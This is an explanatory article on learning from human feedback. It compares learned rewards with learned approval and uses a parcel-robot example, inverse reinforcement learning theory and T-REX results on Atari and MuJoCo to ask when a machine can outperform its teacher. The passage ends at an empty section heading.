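# Can a machine outperform its human teacher? Learned rewards and learned approval compared

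## Demonstrations, rankings and approval: what a machine can learn from a person

Learning from human feedback is machine learning in which a person supplies the standard of success that a programmer would otherwise have to write as a formula. The person may perform the task, compare attempts at it, or approve and disapprove of single actions while the machine works. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks that call for such methods, because it is unclear how to define success at them in terms of a robot's sensor readings. Chatbots are the best-known product of these methods. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train chatbots, traces the technique through Christiano's experiments on video games to TAMER, a method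 from 2009 that learns a trainer's approval.

A teacher may be mediocre at the task, and whether the machine can surpass them depends largely on what it learns from them. It can estimate what the person wants and then search for ways to achieve it, as in T-REX, a 2019 method that learns from ranked attempts. Or it can estimate how the person would rate each action and take the one with the highest estimated rating, as TAMER does.

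### A robot with a parcel

The terms for both routes come from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A small example is enough to introduce them.

A robot has to carry a parcel to a customer's door. Its *state* is where it stands, and its *actions* are the moves it can make there. A *policy* is a rule that determines which action it takes in each state, such as "at the junction, turn into the street". The *reward* is a number for each state the robot arrives in, say 5 for the door and −1 for anywhere else, to discourage delay. The robot starts at a junction and can reach the door in three moves through the courtyard or four along the street. The *return* of an attempt is the sum of its rewards, which is −1 − 1 + 5 = 3 through the courtyard and −1 − 1 − 1 + 5 = 2 along the street.

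Often later rewards count for less than earlier ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard definition, in which each further step multiplies the reward by another *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy notes that 1 − γ can be read as the probability that the task ends at the next step. With γ = 0.9, the courtyard has a return of 2.15 and the street about 0.94. With γ = 0, the agent is *myopic*, meaning that only the first reward counts. Both routes start with −1, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. The rest of the example uses γ = 1, which leaves the returns at 3 and 2.

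The *action value* is the expected return from taking an action now and following a given policy afterwards. The robot has nothing more to decide after the junction, so the action values there are 3 for the courtyard and 2 for the street. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the value of what the policy usually does in that state. If the robot's policy always takes the street, turning into the courtyard has an advantage of 3 − 2 = 1. Measured against the best possible policy, the courtyard has an advantage of 0 and the street −1. The best policy always takes an action with the highest value, so no advantage measured against it is positive.

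### Three ways to teach it

A person can give a *demonstration* by, for example, driving a robot to a door while the machine records the states the robot passes through, and usually the actions too. This requires skill at the task and a way to use that skill through the machine's body. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), which introduced T-REX, mentions a novice trying to guide a robot through a household chore by hand, and complex video games that even fairly expert players struggle to play optimally. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the paper behind TAMER, adds robots with more moving parts than a simple control panel can handle, and simulated helicopters, which take an expert to fly.

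The person can instead watch several finished deliveries and put them in order from worst to best. This *ranking* requires no driving. The person has to understand the aim well enough to tell a better delivery from a worse one, but does not have to explain the difference. The machine has to work out what made one attempt better. Ranking can also be quick. Christiano and colleagues cut attempts into clips of one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. Experiments with several hundred to several thousand comparisons therefore used between half an hour and five hours of human time.

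*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which studies both comparisons and scores, attributes the popularity of comparisons to an assumption that people find them easier. Christiano and colleagues found the same in practice, with raters giving consistent comparisons much more readily than consistent scores. They also found that even when a program, not a person, supplied error-free feedback, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores on the robotics tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there. On video games, neither was consistently better.

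*Approval* is given while the attempt is still going on. The trainer watches the robot and presses one button for good and another for bad, or says "yes" and "no". Knox and Stone write that the trainer only has to be able to observe the behaviour, judge its quality and send a signal that converts to a number. This suits a trainer who can tell that something went badly but could not say what the robot should have done instead. In one respect, though, approval requires more of the trainer than ranking does, because the trainer has to judge a move before seeing its consequences. For example, turning into the street looks harmless, and only a trainer who knows about the courtyard will press the button for bad. Knox and Stone's method relies on an attentive trainer to take such long-term effects into account.

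The signals also differ in how much they narrow down the goal. Suppose the machine has seen only one delivery, through the courtyard. A reward of 5 at the door would make that route a sensible choice, but so would a reward of 0 everywhere, which makes all routes equally good. Brown and colleagues point out that ranking one attempt above another is enough to rule out the all-zero reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) generalises the point in a proposition. A demonstration constrains the reward only relative to other attempts from the same starting state, while a person can compare any two attempts wherever they began, so comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward. The proposition assumes optimal demonstrations and comparisons across all possible attempts, so its guarantee doesn't cover a person who ranks a dozen poor deliveries.

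### From comparisons to scores

A list of preferences is not yet a reward. The usual bridge is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. If attempts A and B have returns $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

The courtyard and the street have returns of 3 and 2, so the formula gives 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or a 73% chance that the person prefers the courtyard. Equal returns give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap matters, so returns of 103 and 102 also give 73%. Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points predicts who will win. A gap of 1 in return corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

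To learn the reward, the machine uses the formula in reverse, estimating the returns from the person's choices. It starts with an arbitrary guess at the reward of each state, usually the output of a neural network. It adds up the guesses over each clip, calculates the probability P of the person's actual choice, and adjusts the guesses to reduce the loss, −ln P, summed over all the recorded choices. If the current guesses give the courtyard a return of 3 and the street a return of 2, choosing the courtyard adds 0.31 to the total, while choosing the street adds 1.31 and so changes the guesses more. When the clips are equally long, adding the same constant to every state's reward changes no prediction, so comparing such clips can't determine the absolute level of the reward. Lambert presents the same loss as the standard way to train the reward models behind chatbots, with two answers to one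 question in place of two clips.

The formula already allows for some inconsistency, since 73% is well short of certainty. But it implies that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows, and tired raters can make mistakes even when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, so the predicted probability never rises above 95%.

A harder problem is the assumption that people judge clips by summed reward. Suppose two clips show two moves each. In one, the robot crosses the courtyard and stops just short of the door; in the other, it rolls out into the street and back. Both collect −2, so the formula predicts that people will choose each equally often, though most viewers would presumably prefer the robot that got closer to the door. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*,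 replace summed reward with *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available decisions. They collected people's preferences between clips from a grid-world task, and regret predicted those preferences better than summed reward did. The two formulas agree whenever both attempts start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. For complete deliveries in this example, the courtyard has a regret of 0 and the street has a regret of 1, so the answer is again 73%. The formulas disagree on short clips, which much of the research since 2017 has used.

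### Reward and approval side by side

The two things a machine can learn look alike on paper, since each is a function that returns a number. A learned reward, r(s), scores a state by how far it is what the person wants. Learned approval, H(s,a), scores an action in a state by how the trainer would rate it. At the junction they come apart:

| Move at the junction | Reward of the next state, r(s) | Return of the whole route | Advantage, against the best policy | Trainer's approval, H(s,a) |
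|---|---|---|---|---|
| Into the courtyard | −1 | 3 | 0 | +1 |
| Into the street | −1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |

The robot cannot choose a move directly from the reward column. Even if it has learned r(s) perfectly, it must still plan ahead, or practise with reinforcement learning, to discover that one of two equally unrewarding moves leads to the door sooner. T-REX therefore has two stages, the second of which is a full run of reinforcement learning on the learned reward. With the approval column, the robot can choose immediately by taking the action with the higher number. Knox and Stone remark that a reinforcement learning algorithm could perhaps treat H as a reward, but that this would waste computation, because H already defines a policy.

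The advantage column sits between reward and approval because it is derived from the reward, yet a robot can act on it as directly as on approval. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show that an agent that knows each action's advantage under the optimal policy can behave optimally by picking the action with the largest advantage in each state, with no further learning. A trainer whose ratings ranked the moves in the same order as that column would in effect have done the planning for the robot. If the robot learns the reward instead, it has to do the planning itself.

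That division of labour causes problems when the world changes. Suppose builders close the courtyard. The reward for reaching the door is still correct, and the robot can use it to plan a new route. But its learned approval still favours the turn into the courtyard, which is now a dead end, so the trainer has to come back and correct it. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) identifies this as the main drawback of feedback that an agent acts on myopically. Such feedback can encode a policy but not the general goal, so the trainer must "micromanage". Knox and Stone suggest that a reward that encodes the goal could also lead an agent to more effective behaviour than any the trainer knows, but they point out that maximising an immediate score is far easier than maximising a sum that extends into the future.

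### Games and simulated robots as tests

Two testbeds recur in this research, Atari games and MuJoCo. The Atari games are old console games that researchers run through a software platform, the Arcade Learning Environment. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the platform, describes an interface to hundreds of Atari 2600 games designed to challenge human players. According to *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017), the platform is meant to test general competency across dozens of games, so a method tailored to one of them proves little. MuJoCo is a physics simulator used, among other things, to train simulated walking robots. Brown and colleagues chose three MuJoCo tasks, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, in which the robot must move forward as fast as it can without falling over.

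Both are useful because they come with a *true score*, such as game points or distance covered, which a task like scrambling eggs lacks. Experimenters can hide the score from the agent, train the agent on feedback alone, and then use the score to measure how well it did. The same score can grade a human demonstrator, so the machine and its teacher can be compared directly.

Even with the score hidden, the standard versions of these tasks can reveal something about the goal, because an attempt may end when the robot falls or the player dies. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings, so the agent had to learn that falling is bad from feedback. They also dropped a penalty for joint strain from the robots' true score, because a person watching a video cannot see the strain.

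A program can also use the hidden score to answer the comparisons in place of a person, always preferring the clip that scored higher. Christiano and colleagues ran experiments with this synthetic feedback as well as with human raters. Synthetic feedback is cheap, and it lets researchers vary the number of comparisons at will. But a program that reads the true score never misjudges a clip, so an experiment that uses only synthetic feedback cannot show where human judgement fails.

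## What counts as surpassing a teacher, and why imitation rarely does

Suppose a person drives the parcel robot from the junction to the customer's door ten times. Four deliveries go through the courtyard, with a return of 3 each, and six go along the street, with a return of 2 each. The average return is 2.4 and the best is 3. A robot that always takes the courtyard beats the person's average but only equals their best. Whether it has surpassed its teacher depends on the standard used, and there are at least five.

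### Five yardsticks

Two of them have formal definitions. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced D-REX, a successor to T-REX that generates its own ranked examples. They write $J(\pi \mid R^*)$ for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward $R^*$, and $J(\tau \mid R^*)$ for the return of a single attempt τ. Given a set D of demonstrations, a learned policy $\hat{\pi}$ beats the *average demonstration* if

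$$J(\hat{\pi} \mid R^*) > \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\tau \in D} J(\tau \mid R^*)$$

and it beats the *best demonstration* if

$$J(\hat{\pi} \mid R^*) > \max_{\tau \in D} J(\tau \mid R^*).$$

Surpassing the best demonstration is harder than surpassing the average one, partly because of luck. The policy's average performance has to exceed the demonstrator's luckiest attempt, and the more attempts there are, the luckier the best one is likely to be. With a single demonstration, the two standards are the same.

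The *teacher's own play* is how well the person does the task in their usual way, without a joystick. Demonstrations can understate it because, as Brown and colleagues note, some people who are good at a task struggle to control a robot. Many experiments have no human play to compare with. The demonstrations for D-REX, for example, came from a reinforcement learning program whose training the researchers stopped early so that it would play poorly. An agent that beats those demonstrations has beaten a weak program, and comparing it with a person requires a separate measurement.

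The *best behaviour the teacher would recognise* can be much better than anything the teacher can do. A clumsy driver, for example, can still recognise a quick, smooth delivery. This yardstick marks the judgement ceiling, which matters most for agents that seek approval. The last yardstick is the *optimum*, the highest return that any policy can reach. In the parcel example the optimum is 3, and four of the ten deliveries already reach it, so no robot could beat the best demonstration.

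### Slips and mistaken beliefs

A machine can outperform a person without knowing anything the person doesn't. Suppose a route has ten junctions and the person knows the right turn at each, but makes it only 90% of the time, and one wrong turn spoils the run. If the slips are independent, the person completes $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of runs cleanly. A machine with the same knowledge that never slips completes all of them. The gap grows with the length of the task. At twenty junctions, the person completes only 12% of runs cleanly.

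Now suppose the person never slips, but wrongly believes that the last turn is a left. They fail every run, and so does a machine that adopts the belief and never slips. In a recording of many runs, a slip appears as a rare departure from the usual turn, but the mistaken left appears every time, as a correct turn would.

### Why cloning ends near the average

*Behavioural cloning* is the most direct form of imitation. It trains a policy to make the demonstrator's recorded actions as probable as possible in the states where the demonstrator took them. A policy that perfectly fit the ten-junction driver would, like the driver, turn correctly 90% of the time at each junction, and so finish 35% of its runs. Brown and colleagues therefore expect a cloned policy to match the demonstrator's average performance, or at best to do slightly better if the demonstrator's mistakes are nearly uniformly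 random.

Real clones add errors of their own. If the clone also makes its own mistake at one junction in twenty, its rate of correct turns falls to 85.5% and its share of clean runs to 21%. An error can also take it somewhere the demonstrator never visited, where it has no examples to follow.

The D-REX experiments included cloning as a baseline, along with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until a second network can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrations. These were the scores on two simulated robots and seven Atari games:

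| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 |
| Q*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 738 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 |
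| Space Invaders | 539 | 930 | 427 | 365 |

Cloning and GAIL each fell short of the average demonstration on six of the nine tasks, even though the researchers reported only the best of three training runs. Each beat the best demonstration on one task. Cloning did so on Q*bert by 164 points, but that margin means little because its scores varied so much from game to game (a standard deviation of 721). GAIL more than doubled the best demonstration's score on Hopper. That gap is too large to put down to luck, and the simple account of copying does not predict it.

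*Imitation learning* methods train an agent to reproduce an expert's behaviour. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, treats the limit on their performance as a matter of design, since their main objective is to replicate the expert and not to find better solutions. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects to the assumption that the expert is optimal. A method that assumes this has no room to improve on the expert, and it also rules out much useful data, because demonstrations that nobody has checked for optimality are cheaper and easier to get.

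### Why classic inverse reinforcement learning stays close to the demonstrator

Classic inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods mostly fail to surpass the teacher because of how they use the demonstrations. In principle, a machine that works out what a person wants should be able to pursue it more competently than the person did.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$, with unknown weights $w^*$. In highway driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another and whether it is in the middle lane. For a policy π, the vector μ(π) contains the discounted sum of each feature over an attempt, averaged over attempts. The policy's expected return is then $w^* \cdot \mu(\pi)$.

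Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It looks for weights under which the expert outscores every policy found so far by the widest possible margin, trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights, and repeats until the margin is smaller than some tolerance ε. It can then mix the policies so that their combined totals lie within ε of the expert's. With weights of limited size, this implies

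$$|w^* \cdot \mu(\pi) - w^* \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The result holds whatever the true weights are, which is a real strength, as Abbeel and Ng do not claim to recover the expert's reward and assume only that the expert is trying to maximise it, "without necessarily succeeding". But the inequality limits the difference in both directions. If the expert is poor, so is the learner.

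In the parcel example, matching the demonstrator's totals means taking the courtyard on four deliveries in ten, which gives the same average of 2.4. One policy in the mix always takes the courtyard and would beat the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer could test the policies in the mix and pick one. The improvement would then come from the designer's ability to judge deliveries, which the demonstrations do not provide.

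A second difficulty is that the usual aim of IRL, a reward that makes the demonstrations look optimal or nearly so, is too easy to meet. Even an all-zero reward meets it, because every behavior then scores the same. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell responded in 2000 by choosing, among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, one that also scores well on further criteria, so that it separates good policies from bad ones. This rules out the zero reward, but it still assumes the expert is optimal, so the expert's habitual errors become goals.

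In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) used probabilities to deal with the ambiguity. Their model makes a path's probability proportional to $e^R$, where R is its total reward, so better paths are more likely but worse ones remain possible. Among all the ways of matching the demonstrator's feature totals, it selects the one that adds no further preference between paths. They tested it on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The goal was to predict the drivers' routes, so the model was meant to reproduce their habits. On average, its predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route.

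It is less welcome in a robot that should improve on its teacher. The demonstrator took the street in six of the ten deliveries and the courtyard in four, so the formula gives the street a reward ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher than the courtyard's. A robot that samples its routes from the fitted probabilities averages 2.4, like the demonstrator. A robot that maximises the learned reward takes the street every time and scores only 2. Had the demonstrator taken the courtyard six times and the street four, the maximising robot would have scored 3 and the demonstrator 2.6. The method can therefore remove occasional slips, and Brown and colleagues grant in the T-REX paper that it tolerates limited suboptimality, but it learns a mistake that the demonstrator makes most of the time as a preference.

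### When the designer knows which features are good

The learner can do better if someone tells it which way each feature counts. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, keep Abbeel and Ng's weighted sum but define every feature so that more of it is better, other things being equal. The weights are still unknown, but none is negative. They then set up a game in which the learner chooses a policy ψ (possibly a mix of several) and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the expert:

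$$v^* = \max_{\psi} \min_{w} \left[ w \cdot \mu(\psi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E) \right]$$

The value $v^*$ cannot be negative, because for any weights the opponent might choose, some policy is optimal and so does at least as well as the expert. With enough demonstrations, the algorithm very probably finds a policy whose return is at least the expert's plus $v^* - \varepsilon$. This guarantee doesn't limit how far the policy can surpass the expert. But a strictly positive $v^*$ is a demanding condition, because the opponent can put all the weight on any one feature, so some policy must beat the expert on every feature at once.

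Syed and Schapire tried this on a simulated three-lane highway with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed without regard for other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied both the speed and the collisions. The new algorithm kept the speed and cut collisions to 0.5 per second. Nothing can be faster than top speed, so $v^*$ was zero. The theorem therefore guaranteed only that the learner would be about as good as the expert, but the learner was better.

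A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The older method did the same, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. The new algorithm produced the same figures with no expert, which suggests that its advantage here came entirely from the designer's knowledge. A designer who is unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both the feature and its negative, but Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature forces $v^*$ to zero, and the algorithm loses its advantage and goes back to mimicking the expert.

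### When copying averages out errors

The ten-junction driver turns correctly nine times in ten, so a copy that always made the driver's most frequent turn would always turn correctly. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Transcendence* when this works for generative models, which learn to predict what people would write or play next. They define transcendence as a model trained only to imitate achieving a higher expected reward than the best of the experts who produced its data.

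Plain imitation provably cannot surpass the best expert if every expert is equally likely to have supplied any given answer, because the fitted model is an average of the experts, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model turns its predictions into choices, can change this. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move as often as it predicts that people would. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the experts. Even with a single expert, if that expert chooses correctly except for a fixed share of entirely random answers, imitation at a low enough temperature does better than the expert.

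The researchers tested the theory on chess. Programs had been beating world champions since 1997, so the question of interest was where the skill came from. The researchers took human games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training data contained only the text of the moves and the result, with no board, rules or ratings. Each model then played 300 games against the chess engine Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than even the strongest players they had learned from.

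The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that this is not true of players rated 1500 and 2000. In support, they found that the choice of moves became less varied as the rating limit rose, but they could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames, so the evidence is only suggestive. The gains from lowering the temperature came mainly from a small number of positions. The estimated chance of winning rose by about 2 percentage points on average and by more than 5 in some positions, as one would expect if the vote works by removing blunders. Zhang and colleagues report no sign of solutions a human expert could not have devised.

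Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, using invented facts about fictional people and places. They trained a small language model on text from simulated experts, who each knew a fraction of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% correctly at temperature 0. This is possible because about 20 experts agree on the true answer to each question, while the other 80 are spread over many false ones. If those 80 shared a misconception, it would outnumber the true answer four to one, and the model would repeat it. Abreu and colleagues raise the same problem for real non-experts, who often make the same errors.

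A model may surpass its teachers in two ways even when a simple vote among them would fail. People may write more about subjects they know, so that correct answers outnumber common errors in the data. Or the model may combine facts from different people. For example, one expert may know who someone's employer is, and another where that employer is based. Both ways need a varied group of teachers, because a model trained on a single demonstrator with a settled bad habit has no other examples to outweigh it.

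A learner can also improve through exploration. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds two bonuses to imitation, one for trying actions whose results are uncertain and one for reaching states unlike those in the demonstrations. It reports scores above the expert's on Atari and MuJoCo tasks. Exploration presumably helps there because an unfamiliar screen in a game often means progress. The same bonuses could do harm in a task where unfamiliar states are mostly dangerous.

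### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

Each of these exceptions relies on an assumption about what counts as a mistake. Averaging counts unusual choices as mistakes, while Syed and Schapire's designer specifies that collisions are bad, whoever causes them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a machine cannot learn what counts as a mistake from behaviour alone.

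"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person as a pair, a reward R and a *planner* p. The planner is a function that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's competence and biases. The machine observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Even if it has observed enough to predict every move, it can't identify R from the policy alone, because the paper proves that for any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

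A demonstrator might use the street on every delivery for any of three reasons. Each predicts the same drive every day, but a helpful robot would take a different route depending on which was true. If the demonstrator wants to be quick and does not know about the courtyard, the robot would take the courtyard. If they like the street and plan perfectly, it would take the street. If they want to keep the customer waiting and are bad at it, it would take a long detour.

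When many explanations fit the evidence, the standard advice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and argue that this favours the wrong ones. Among the simplest are a person who has no goals and just behaves this way, and a person whose only goal at each moment is to do exactly what they are doing. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program, so a person who wants something and a person who wants its opposite but systematically fails to get it are about equally simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that a sensible account of a human being is longer because it has to include the details of human bias, such as why irrelevant numbers sway the price people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The results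 on simplicity also assume a "reasonable" programming language, but the basic theorem doesn't depend on that assumption or on the conjecture.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result to show that, whatever policy a completely ignorant machine adopts, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Watching the person in more settings does not necessarily help if the person's planner is unknown. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observing an agent under two discount factors, or in worlds that work differently enough, can determine its reward up to a constant, but it assumes that the agent chooses according to a known formula, with a known amount of randomness.

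Abbeel and Ng's guarantee still holds because it never requires the machine to separate the demonstrator's goals from mistakes. A machine that matches the demonstrator's totals earns the same return, whatever weights the reward gives them, and that return includes the effects of the demonstrator's mistakes. To do better than the demonstrator on purpose, the machine needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want or how they fall short of it. They note that people judge one another's irrationality all the time and often agree, so people must share such assumptions.

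Designers can make several such assumptions, each with different drawbacks. Assuming the demonstrator is optimal narrows down the possible rewards much further but leaves the machine no room to improve on the demonstrator. Assuming the demonstrator is *noisily rational*, so that worse mistakes are rarer, allows for slips, but repeated mistakes still mislead the machine, as in the 60–40 example. Designers can also model a particular weakness, as earlier researchers did for short-sighted planning. If the model accounts for the courtyard missing from the driver's map, ten trips along the street are no longer evidence that the driver likes the street.

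The person can also give a different kind of evidence by ranking finished attempts, assuming they mostly rank better ones higher. A driver who has only taken the street may still rank a delivery through the courtyard first after watching it.

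## Learning a reward from ranked poor demonstrations

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation) starts from a set of attempts, possibly all poor, that someone has ranked from worst to best. It needs only the states each attempt passed through, not the actions, and the person's work is over before the agent begins to practise.

### From a ranking to a policy

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used twelve recordings of play, which give 66 pairs. That is very little data for a neural network that has to interpret video frames, so T-REX makes more pairs from short clips. It repeatedly picks two recordings at random, cuts a clip of the same length from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked recording as better. The twelve recordings yielded 6,000 labelled pairs, with clips 50 to 100 observations long. For the walking robots, the researchers made 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips.

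Some of these labels are wrong, because a clip from the worse game sometimes shows better play than the clip it is compared with. Training relies on the correct labels outnumbering the wrong ones. On Atari, the researchers also made the clip from the better game start no earlier than the clip from the worse game. This worked better than choosing clips at random, probably because it never compares the end of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and because it favours rewards that rise as a game progresses. Short clips failed on Enduro, a racing game, so the researchers instead compared nearly whole games with most of the frames left out.

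A network then scores every observation in both clips, and the sum of each clip's scores is its estimated return. Training minimises the same Bradley–Terry loss as before, also called cross-entropy loss, with the choices taken from the ranking. The researchers blacked out the game score and remaining lives on the screen, since the network could otherwise have learned just to read the score. This stage is an ordinary classification problem, and the agent doesn't play during it.

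The last stage is reinforcement learning. An agent plays for 50 million frames and learns with PPO, a standard algorithm, using the network's scores instead of the game's points. For the walking robots, the researchers added the simulator's usual penalty for straining the joints. The penalty alone did not get a robot to move forward, so the learned reward was essential.

### How a ranking can point past the best example

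Suppose a driver steers the parcel robot to the door three times, in nine, seven and six moves, and ranks the shorter deliveries higher. A reward of 5 at the door and −1 anywhere else gives the three deliveries returns of −3, −1 and 0. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts an 88% chance that the driver prefers seven moves to nine, 73% for six over seven, and 95% for six over nine. The total loss is 0.49, compared with 2.08 for a reward of zero everywhere. The same reward gives a return of 3 to the three-move trip through the courtyard, which the driver has never made, so a robot that plans with this reward will take that route.

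Brown and colleagues look for a reward that explains why one delivery was better than another, whereas classic inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that justifies the deliveries it was given. The nine-move delivery is therefore useful even though nobody would want to copy it, because comparing it with the others shows how to improve.

The robot could still draw the wrong conclusion from the ranking. A reward that gave points for landmarks, with the most for those on the six-move route and the fewest for those on the nine-move route, would reproduce the ranking equally well, and a robot that maximised it would follow the six-move route again. Brown and colleagues suggest that accidental explanations like this are harder to fit to thousands of comparisons. Their later D-REX paper gives a condition under which improvement is certain, but the evidence for T-REX itself is experimental.

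### Games and walking robots

In the main experiments, Brown and colleagues generated the demonstrations and rankings without human players or judges. They trained PPO agents on the true score, saved copies at intervals early in training, let each copy play, and ranked the attempts by true score. The table shows the results on eight Atari games. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which crowd workers ranked the same attempts.

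| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by crowd workers | Crowd's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63.0% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88.1% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 58.6% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 77.6% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 79.6% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 75.9% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80.4% |
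| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 84.7% |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. A version of behavioural cloning that learns from video alone scored below the average demonstration in every game, and GAIL beat the average only on Space Invaders. Some of T-REX's wins are modest in absolute terms. For example, its score of −2 on Pong still means losing to the computer opponent. Its score of 32,346 on Q*bert came from a repeatable scoring trick that no demonstration contained. T-REX failed completely on Hero, a maze game with several objectives.

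These figures are the best of three training runs for each game. The researchers picked the best run by its true score, which a person using T-REX on a real task would not have. They picked the rival methods' runs the same way. The wide margin on Breakout would probably remain if the scores were averaged across runs, but the margin on Seaquest might not.

The results for walking robots are averages over five training runs and so are more reliable. Brown and colleagues gave T-REX several sets of attempts for each robot, beginning with only the worst. The scores are distances travelled:

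| Robot | Attempts used | Best attempt | T-REX, ranked by true score | T-REX, ranked by time | PPO trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
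| Hopper | worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant | worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
| Ant | worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

T-REX beat the best attempt in seven of the eight sets. The exception was on Ant, where it covered less than a seventh of the distance of the best of the 40 attempts. On Hopper it twice came close to what PPO achieved with the true reward, once after learning from nine attempts in which the robot barely moved. But the result still depended on the quality of the attempts. In the worst HalfCheetah attempts the robot crawled, and the agent that learned from them also crawled, but faster. The agent approached the best possible gait only when it learned from the best of the three HalfCheetah sets.

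### When people demonstrate or rank

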